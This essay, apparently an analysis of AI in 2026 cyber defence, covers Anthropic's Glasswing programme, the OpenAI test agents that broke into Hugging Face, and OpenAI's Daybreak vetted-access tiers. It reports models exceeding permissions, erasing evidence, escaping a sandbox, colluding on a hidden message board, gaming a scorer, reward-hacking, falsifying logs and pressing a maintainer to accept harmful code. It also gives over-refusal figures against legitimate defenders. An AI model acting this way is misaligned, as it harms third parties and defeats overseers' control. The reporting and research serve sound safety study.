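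Patching one of its high or critical findings took two weeks on average. Some maintainers told Anthropic that they had too few people and asked it to slow down. Important projects may have only a handful of unpaid maintainers, or none. Installing patches is also slow. Gunnar Hellekson of the software company Red Hat estimates in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) that the 500 largest American companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. He also says that, by some measures, attackers now exploit flaws a week before defenders know they exist.

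Repair went much faster where the organisation that found the flaws also owned the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. Companies using Claude Security, a product for checking one's own code, repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview. Unlike many open-source projects, these companies had paid engineers with the authority to change the code.

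This is a problem for the racing argument because, when repair is the bottleneck, a stronger bug finder mostly adds to the backlog of unfixed bugs. Funding maintainers would then protect more people than reaching the next model sooner. Some of that money has arrived. Red Hat and IBM announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches.

A supporter of racing can reply that better AI will take over the repairs as well. Many partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches, and in principle a model could do most of the checking. That would help the maintainers much more than it would help a hospital that cannot switch off its equipment to install an update. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings* that critical infrastructure is especially hard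 to patch, and that it is unclear how much organisations with fewer resources will benefit.

The delay also gives attackers an opening. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warned in April that attackers would gain more than defenders from AI of this kind, because defenders had built their patching routines for a slower pace. On the November figures, if an attacker had independently found 100 of the 5,087 reported flaws at random, about 88 would still have had no patch. The unpatched share of dangerous flaws may be lower, since maintainers probably fix those first. But Anthropic counts a patch as soon as the maintainer releases it, whether or not anyone has installed it.

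### Can anyone check the numbers?

The security expert Bruce Schneier criticised the May update in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He called Glasswing a fantastic PR move and said there was "something fishy" about the data. Almost none of the flaws had patches, and he considered it a big problem that Anthropic refused to release details and expected people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

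Anthropic has a good reason for withholding the details, because publishing an unpatched flaw tells attackers where to look. It follows the usual practice of waiting 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most of the 90 days still lay ahead, some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded.

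Schneier's complaint about secrecy is stronger than his claim about the model. As a reader pointed out under his post, he could hardly know that Mythos was no better while the data were secret. Some outside evidence also favoured Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish.

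Anthropic has tried to make its claims checkable later. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Changing a single letter of the description changes the hash. When Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written that exact text by the time it published the hash. A matching hash does not prove that the flaw is real or worth fixing.

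Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed these records since the start. In June, VulnCheck could see only 27 repaired flaws in them, although Anthropic claimed 88 public advisories. Garrity (2026) complained in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic then did not update the records until around the end of the summer. By November they held 7,349 entries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of these, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn by Anthropic. Among the remaining 5,276, Garrity counted 217 publicly documented repairs, or about 4%.

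That is far below the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic counts a patch when the maintainer releases it and names the project only after the waiting period ends, so outsiders could check about a third of the patches it claimed. The waiting period explains less of the gap as time passes, because by November 90 days had gone by for everything Anthropic had reported in May.

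Anthropic classes 94.2% of reviewed findings as true positives. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The rate shows that the model usually describes a real flaw, but not that the flaw is new or matters much.

Anthropic has begun to hand more of the checking to maintainers. In October it introduced a scanner that lets them request a search of their own code and review the results themselves. By then it had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything at once, though it later removed many duplicates from its count. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and he had confirmed six as low-severity ones. This is only one project,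 but it helps explain why a maintainer might not want more reports.

### How long is the head start?

Defenders lose their advantage when attackers can run a comparable model without supervision, and open-weight models are the most likely way for that to happen. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

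A gap of 4 to 7 months, counted from 7 April, gives the first Glasswing partners until sometime between early August and early November 2026. The power and water companies that joined in June had only about two to five months left.

This is a rough estimate, and probably a pessimistic one for the most difficult attacks, because AISI compared models across a range of tasks and Mythos Preview was an unusually large step forward. The Decoder reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. It did, however, help with attacks without refusing. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. A government could secretly develop such a model sooner.

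Even a four-month lead is long enough to repair a single flaw, since two weeks for the patch and 40 days for a large company to install it come to less than two months. The problem is the backlog of flaws. On 2 November, almost seven months after the launch, about 88% of the reported open-source flaws still had no known patch. A longer lead would help only if maintainers had enough people to use it. Anthropic could also have lengthened the partners' lead without building anything faster, by including the water companies from the start.

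### The American order of June 2026

Defenders can lose access to a model suddenly. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Its other models stayed available, so Glasswing partners could still use Mythos Preview. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls, which governments more often apply to goods such as chips.

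Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, for the publicly available Fable 5. Anthropic said the method mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent legal process. It warned that the same standard would stop nearly every new frontier model.

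This is only Anthropic's side of the dispute. If its description is accurate, the episode illustrates dual use, since the request that alarmed the government is one a defender would routinely make. The suspension did not last. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, and in October Anthropic offered its successor, Mythos 5.1, to approved security teams. But a foreign water company that had built its security around one of the suspended models would have lost it that evening, through no fault of its own. The premise that defenders will have the AI in time therefore also assumes that they will keep access to it.

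### Who would notice if the model misbehaved?

Anthropic decides who may join Glasswing and what security requirements they must meet. The partner, as operator, sees what the model does on its systems. Ji questions whether AI companies should set the terms of such partnerships and choose whom to invite, because governments have traditionally had a larger role in them. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually be a better home for the work. In October it moved the partners into one of three tiers of vetted access, a system OpenAI also uses. Approved users face fewer automatic blocks, so it matters more that someone watches what the model does.

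According to IT Brew, Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview described an early case in which the model gave itself permissions it had not been granted and arranged for the evidence to be erased. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April.

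AISI had a similar experience in the same month. It ran 122 attempts at cybersecurity challenges with seven models, and in 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm. Glasswing relies on maintainers like this one to fix the vulnerabilities such models find, and they now have to consider that a stranger offering code may be an AI agent under test.

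AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything, as Scientific American explains. It had also switched off the filters that normally stop people from misusing GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people. The test therefore does not measure how often such models would misbehave for an ordinary customer, but it does show that a model can exceed its instructions while pursuing a goal its operator set. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that a second testing organisation reported similar incidents on the same day.

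A Glasswing partner running a penetration test may give the model much the same things AISI did, including a difficult target, hacking tools and an internet connection. Zhuo and colleagues would cut that connection, which would probably have prevented all 19 actions, but a partner cannot test a live online service without it. The other safeguard is quick detection. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had been active from 25 to 28 July. AISI exists to look for dangerous behaviour in AI models, and a company that mainly wants its bugs fixed may take longer to notice it.

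## The Hugging Face breach: AI on both sides

In early July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face used AI to spot the intrusion and work out what the intruders had done, so this is one of the few real cases of people using AI to defend against AI.

Hugging Face's alarm system, which was designed for defence, used a language model to sort security signals. The team then analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a general open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This model was defensive only because of who used it and what they used it for. The case mainly tests two premises of the racing argument: that only comparable AI can stop dangerous AI, and that building faster adds less danger than the defence removes.

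### From the break-in to OpenAI's admission

On 7 July OpenAI restarted tests of its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. The tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous requests and used versions of the models that refused less. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the hacking, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

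The agents reached the internet on 8 July and got into the systems that run Hugging Face's platform on Saturday 11 July. The security team cut off their access on 13 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 of the agents' actions. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 44% of those actions took place on that Saturday.

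Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's research systems led its staff to an ExploitGym run. A day later they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these after the break-in, so the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible.

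According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be related to the tests. OpenAI reported in August that they also downloaded four private code repositories. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem for the Cloud Security Alliance, says on the site of the training institute SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. The agents had left test code everywhere, and the team couldn't tell it from real malicious software.

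### Seven hundred agents and an imaginary check

Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to the others.

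The three researchers found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face had concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had already worked out which answers the scorer would accept, but their written reasoning shows that they expected it to check how they had got those answers too, and they were looking for a way to fool that check. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never built such a check.

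This account has its own weaknesses. The researchers had over a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers say the report notes any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

### How AI helped the defenders

A large platform produces far more security signals than people can read, and most of them are harmless. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort them and look for signals that mean little individually but together suggest an intrusion. The company first noticed the attack this way, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

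Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that Hugging Face's AI connected the signals of the attack, but the alert never reached the staff on call. noze reports that the system did not rate the alerts as urgent enough while the attack was under way. A better paging system might have let staff respond much earlier that weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

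The second job was to find out what the intruders had done. The team ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from false trails. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The claim is believable, because at one minute per event the log would keep twelve people busy for about three working days, and many events needed more than a minute because the intruders had disguised their data.

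The disguise mattered for safety as well as speed. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys, according to noze, and the team found the rest after decoding the data. Without decoding it, the team might not have known to replace the other three quarters.

### Why the hosted models refused

Hugging Face first tried hosted models, which run on the provider's computers. It had to submit real attack commands and malicious code in bulk for the analysis, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

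Anthropic had chosen to accept refusals like these, which kept a company under attack from getting the help it needed. Two weeks earlier, on 30 June, it had made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 available again, with stricter safeguards against hacking, after the US government lifted its restrictions. The Stack quotes Anthropic's admission that its filters deliberately block some probably harmless requests, because a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through.

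Suppose 1,000 people submit the same piece of malicious code to a model, and 990 of them are defenders. A filter that checks only the code has to treat them all the same. Blocking everyone is worthwhile only if the answer would let the average attacker do more than 99 times as much harm as the average defender would suffer without it. That may well be true of the most dangerous requests. It is less likely if the ten attackers can get the same answer from a model without a filter.

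AI models can be more likely to refuse defenders who explain who they are. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend networks against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. The refusal rate was 30.5% for requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. It was 21.8% when students mentioned that they were authorised or on the defending team, and 11.6% when they did not. Students who mentioned this may have made more sensitive requests, so the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove the claim. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

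Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. The three models in the study date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about Opus or Fable. The models refused none of the students' requests for log analysis, whereas Hugging Face's were refused, presumably because its logs were full of attack code. Campbell and colleagues also warn that an automated defender may handle a refusal worse than a person would. A person can rephrase the question, but an agent might skip the step and report that the job is done.

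### What each watcher could see

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, then about a month old, to decode the intruders' data. The team ran a compressed version of the model on its own machines, so nothing the intruders had left behind, including stolen passwords, had to leave the company.

This choice removed the provider's monitoring, because neither Z.ai nor Anthropic could see the work. Hugging Face, as the operator, could still log everything the analysis agents did and switch them off. That was probably enough for this job, because the agents were reading records of an attack and had no need to act on anyone else's network. Someone still had to check the agents' conclusions, especially because the logs contained so many false trails.

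A criminal who runs GLM-5.2 is also free from the provider's monitoring and becomes the operator. The developer of the model used in the attack on Hugging Face had switched off its own safeguards. Hugging Face had first guessed that the attackers were using either an open-weight model or a hosted one whose safeguards they had bypassed.

### Three lessons from one refusal

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do anyway (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). He is right that the refusals got in the defenders' way. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that Hugging Face tried American models before it turned to a Chinese one. Sacks's argument holds for anything that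 GLM-5.2 can already do for an attacker, since refusing those tasks mostly inconveniences honest people, but it does not cover what only the best closed models can do.

He also left out the attacking side of the breach, which nobody outside the two companies knew about on 20 July. The attacking models were running without their usual safeguards. After the breach, OpenAI tested how often its agents attacked systems outside their task. When the agents ran with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate in the research setup. In other experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in them, but they suggest that safeguards could have prevented the attack, even though safeguards later made it harder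 to investigate.

Anthropic's filters judged what Hugging Face submitted, and a defender's request looks like an attacker's. A reviewer that judges actions has more evidence for telling the two apart, because an investigator reads the malicious code while an attacker runs it on someone else's computer.

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, drew a different lesson. He told Fortune that attackers' agents do not respect guardrails and that "defenders need the same capabilities". He said that open models are the fastest way to give everyone those capabilities, and that they let a company work in an emergency without asking permission. His business depends on open models, though that doesn't make him wrong. But attackers can use open models too, and not every defender can. A commenter on the company's disclosure pointed out that Hugging Face has powerful chips to spare when it gets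 hacked, and wondered what smaller targets would do.

Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure than either man, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It passed its complaint on to the providers and advised others to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model that runs on their own machines. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face vetted access to its models, which should reduce refusals. Lee would still want a tested local model, because a provider may not grant an exception in time during an emergency.

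### Did the defence need comparable AI?

Delangue's own team seems to have managed with GLM-5.2, a less capable model than those the attackers had. Forlini relays a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The attackers used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI describes as even more capable. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was also several months behind the closed frontier models on cyber tasks.

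A weaker model was enough for the defenders partly because their work was easier. They had to read a record of what had already happened, whereas the attackers had to find flaws that nobody knew about. The defenders also had their own platform's logs and recovered some of the agents' logs from a computer the agents had used as a base.

GLM-5.2 helped reconstruct the attack but did nothing to slow it. The agents went from their first foothold on a single machine to high-level control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face was also lucky. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical report, told Fortune that the agents only simulated the destructive commands they sent to the cloud service. Many of the agents' runs also ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The attack was already winding down when the security team cut the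 intruders off on 13 July. An attacker who wanted to destroy the platform might have done so on Saturday night, before the team cut off access.

Better AI might have helped before the attack. OpenAI recommends that organisations continually attack their own systems with AI agents. A defender may well need a model about as good as the attacker's to find unknown flaws before the attacker does. This is the best support the breach offers for the premise of comparable capability.

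Other defences would not have needed a frontier model. According to Tech Trenches, Hugging Face considered the weaknesses in its systems familiar ones that a skilled human attacker could also have found. noze blames the worst of the damage on ordinary mistakes, including an account that had far more authority than it needed. Lee recommends planting fake passwords and systems throughout a network. Agents cannot easily tell these from real ones, and any attempt to use one is a clear sign of an intruder.

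A supporter of racing can still point out that Hugging Face needed a very good model, and that GLM-5.2 exists because Chinese companies have been trying to catch up with American ones. A slower industry would have produced a weaker defender, but it would also have produced weaker attackers, and this attack might not have happened.

### An attacker from a leading laboratory

This attack came from one of the American companies that are supposed to provide the defence, whereas people who argue for racing usually expect the danger to come from a foreign government, a careless competitor or a criminal gang. Schneier says that if the model had been Chinese, the result would have been an international crisis. He also wonders why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI under American computer-crime law. He compares the breach to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 after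 its author's experiment got out of control.

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training left one another messages and found a way onto the internet, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using a message board during an ExploitGym test, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after a service crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. Staff took the service offline and closed the gaps they knew about, and the tests resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for handling such incidents had not understood what the message board meant. The agents were back on the internet the day after the tests resumed.

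OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. Attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during one training run that contributed to the model.

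When OpenAI tightened its controls after the breach, it said that this came "at the cost of research velocity", which means that the looser controls had allowed faster research. This is the trade-off in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams give up safety to move faster. None of this proves that competition caused the breach. One breach is also not enough to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but it makes it harder to assume that the defender's own AI will rarely fail.

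Supporters of racing can fairly reply that OpenAI was doing defensive work, since it ran these tests to measure how dangerous its models were and to design safeguards. They can add that the agents did limited harm and that every other developer now knows what to look for. One of the outside researchers, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. Amodei later cited the breach as a reason to slow down. The supporters' argument works only if developers act on such warnings, and OpenAI had restarted its tests two days after the last warning.

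OpenAI both provided and operated the attacking agents, so it had the best possible view of them, but it did not connect them with the attack until 20 July. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their work. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they checked, while OpenAI says the attempts it saw did not affect the logs its monitors use.

Hugging Face, the company under attack, was the first party outside OpenAI to notice the agents and act against them. Wijk and colleagues arrived on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended. They could study how the agents behaved between late June and 13 July, but their terms did not cover the warnings in May or how OpenAI ran its own investigation. The public therefore has mostly OpenAI's word on whether it can be relied on to watch its own agents.

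## OpenAI Daybreak: how vetted defenders are monitored

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave Hugging Face vetted access to its models so that safeguards would block fewer of the platform's requests. OpenAI offers defenders this kind of access through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. A model that refuses less is also more useful to a criminal, so whether the models are defensive depends only on who uses them and for what purpose.

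Daybreak mainly tests the racing argument's fourth premise, that defensive AI will protect people in practice. A model that keeps refusing to help gives a defender little protection. The programme is also relevant to the fifth premise, because OpenAI adds some danger each time it relaxes a safeguard.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

Daybreak grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber, in which OpenAI verified people's identities and then relaxed some of its filters for them. By May 2026 this programme had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a published flaw in widely used web software. At the default level, GPT-5.5 would not write code to exploit the flaw. With Trusted Access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained mainly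 to refuse less, also built a tool for attacking live websites.

In June OpenAI described Trusted Access as the "governance model" for Daybreak. In August it introduced two tiers of vetted access, Blue and Red, and the whole programme is now called Daybreak.

The tiers differ because a filter outside the model may block a request, or the model may decline it because of its training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that Blue removed the outside filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, while Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had also trained to decline less.

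OpenAI tested how often its models answered advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%. Blue therefore made almost no difference to the most aggressive work, which many defenders never need to do.

### The rules in December 2026

OpenAI now has three tiers. Standard applies to anyone who lacks approval or has left Daybreak switched off, and OpenAI considers it suitable for reviewing and patching code. Blue is for work such as analysing malicious software and responding to incidents. Red is for advanced security tests and vulnerability research.

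| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Usual safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Usual safeguards | Usual safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Usual safeguards | Usual safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
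| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval for this model |

A team with only Blue can therefore use GPT-6.2 Astra, but it meets the same filters as the public. To get fewer refusals it has to choose an older or weaker model. (GPT-5.5-Cyber, which the table leaves out, is available only to customers who already had it, and OpenAI will withdraw it from its programming interface in February 2027.)

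Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, prove their identity and log in with a physical security key, a small device that is much harder to steal over the internet than a password. Red is for businesses and other organisations, with a few exceptions. Neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees approval, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

Members at every tier may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They also may not resell their access or use it to run a service for their own customers. Security companies can apply to a separate partner programme instead. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI allowed companies such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and IBM to build the models into their products.

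### One request, step by step

Suppose an electricity company wants to use GPT-6 Cyber to find out whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in its own remote-access server. OpenAI released the model to selected Red customers on 5 November.

1. **Approval.** An administrator applies for the company and describes the planned work. OpenAI checks the organisation, and approves it first for Red and then for GPT-6 Cyber.
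2. **Project.** An owner of the company's OpenAI account switches Red on for one project that only its security staff use. The company also has to register the internet addresses from which it will send requests.
3. **Request.** An engineer sends the request with that project's key, naming both the model and the Red tier. Approval alone does not reduce refusals.
4. **Remaining safeguards.** A filter may still block the request, or the model may decline it. If OpenAI's systems detect enough suspicious activity, they can cut off the whole company temporarily. If the company labels each user's requests, OpenAI can suspend just the user concerned.
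5. **Records.** By default, OpenAI keeps the prompt, the answer and its filters' results for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect someone from harm.

If a customer uses an agent, the customer's own software runs the commands that GPT-6 Cyber proposes. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises customers to compare every command with the agreed scope before running it, reject unauthorised commands, ask a person about risky or ambiguous ones, and stop the agent if nobody is available to review them. Daybreak does not do any of this for customers.

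OpenAI can learn who made a request, what they asked and what the model answered. It usually also sees some of what happened next, because an agent has to send the results of one command back to the model to get the next. But OpenAI cannot tell from a server's name whether the user's company owns it, or from the conversation whether a security firm's client has authorised a test. It also loses sight of an exploit once the user copies it to another machine.

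The electricity company can see all of these things, but only OpenAI can compare the company's requests with those of other customers.

### Keeping no records

Many defenders do not want OpenAI to keep their requests. An investigator may have to submit patient records or details of unpatched flaws, and some organisations have promised their clients that no outside company will store their data.

Zero data retention means the provider keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing them. Approval for Daybreak does not include this, and customers have to apply for it separately. OpenAI's documents give no specific reason for requiring a separate application, but the company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains the general problem that filters checking one request at a time can miss harm that becomes visible only across several.

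For example, someone might ask how a hospital's login system works, then which default passwords its supplier uses, and later ask for a program that tries passwords on many machines. A student or a defender could make any one of these requests. Together they look more like preparation for a break-in, but a provider that deletes each request immediately cannot connect them.

In response, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in August. With zero data retention, the customer's prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls, and automated systems examine related requests there for signs of misuse. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI staff cannot read the content unless the customer shares it, for example in an appeal.

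OpenAI requires GPT-6 Cyber users to set up Private Safety Processing only if their project uses zero data retention. The electricity company could accept the ordinary 30-day logs instead. If it wants zero retention, it must provide the storage and meet further technical and operational requirements.

"Zero retention" therefore describes only what OpenAI keeps. The customer has to store its own prompts, including descriptions of flaws it has not repaired, and protect them from theft. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from an individual customer, for specific models, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. OpenAI must first give written notice, and its staff may then read requests that its filters flag.

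Anthropic also vets security professionals, through its Cyber Verification Program, but in August it planned a stricter policy on records. It would keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even from customers used to zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it expected the decision to be unpopular and that it might hurt its business. Anthropic considered retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. It later softened the rule and planned to let eligible companies keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Both companies have moved towards similar compromises.

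### Do fewer refusals require more monitoring?

OpenAI says it combines its most permissive models with stronger verification and monitoring. This makes sense because refusals restrict everyone, including people the provider knows nothing about. Once the provider relaxes them, it needs another way to stop misuse.

Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tried Red models in a mock power plant, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws that could expose the settings that control when circuit breakers trip.

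Suppose 990 defenders and 10 attackers apply for access, and vetting rejects nine of the attackers and 5% of the defenders. About 940 defenders and one attacker get in. Attackers now make up about 0.1% of users instead of 1%, so the provider has a much better reason to relax its filters. But the remaining attacker, who is probably one of the more convincing liars, gets a much more helpful model.

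Monitoring is supposed to find that attacker. Suppose it detects 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 2% of defenders. It would flag about 19 defenders and usually the attacker, so only about one alert in 22 would be correct. Someone has to investigate each alert before cutting off access, because the flagged user may be a hospital in the middle of an emergency.

Private Safety Processing makes such an investigation harder for OpenAI. An authorised penetration test and a real attack can produce alerts of the same category and severity, and OpenAI staff cannot read the requests to tell which is which. The customer can read them, which works well if the culprit is a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen key. But if the customer is a front for criminals, they will be investigating themselves and will report no misuse.

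Verification becomes stricter as refusals decrease. Standard users don't have to prove that they are defenders, Blue users do, and a Red organisation needs another approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to GPT-6 Cyber, and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour. But a customer with zero retention can use the most permissive model while showing OpenAI less than a Standard user on the default settings does. OpenAI can reasonably reply that many of the organisations it most wants to protect could not use the model without zero retention.

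### Confidential data and small teams

Zero retention solves only part of the confidentiality problem, because the data still leave the organisation. An organisation that cannot allow this even briefly needs to run a model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did.

Smaller defenders may not be able to use zero retention or Private Safety Processing. Both are for eligible business customers, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, neither covers consumer ChatGPT plans. An independent researcher who has Blue access through such a plan cannot get them. A small clinic might qualify as a business, but would have to pay someone to set up and secure the storage.

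The rules on models also favour large organisations. An individual can't apply for Red, so can't get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra. Some researchers have told TechCrunch, according to The Vanguard USA, that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A company that protects a million people does better on that test than a volunteer who maintains one program, even if those people depend on the program.

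OpenAI says that most defensive work does not require its most permissive models, and that it expects to widen access as its checks improve. It has already widened access to GPT-6 Astra, but only for Blue users whose organisations also have Red approval. OpenAI is also offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page. The credits should help defenders who could not afford the models, but not those who cannot get approval. The partner programme may be more useful to the second group, since they can buy a product from an approved security company and leave the vetting to that company.

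### Stolen and mistaken access

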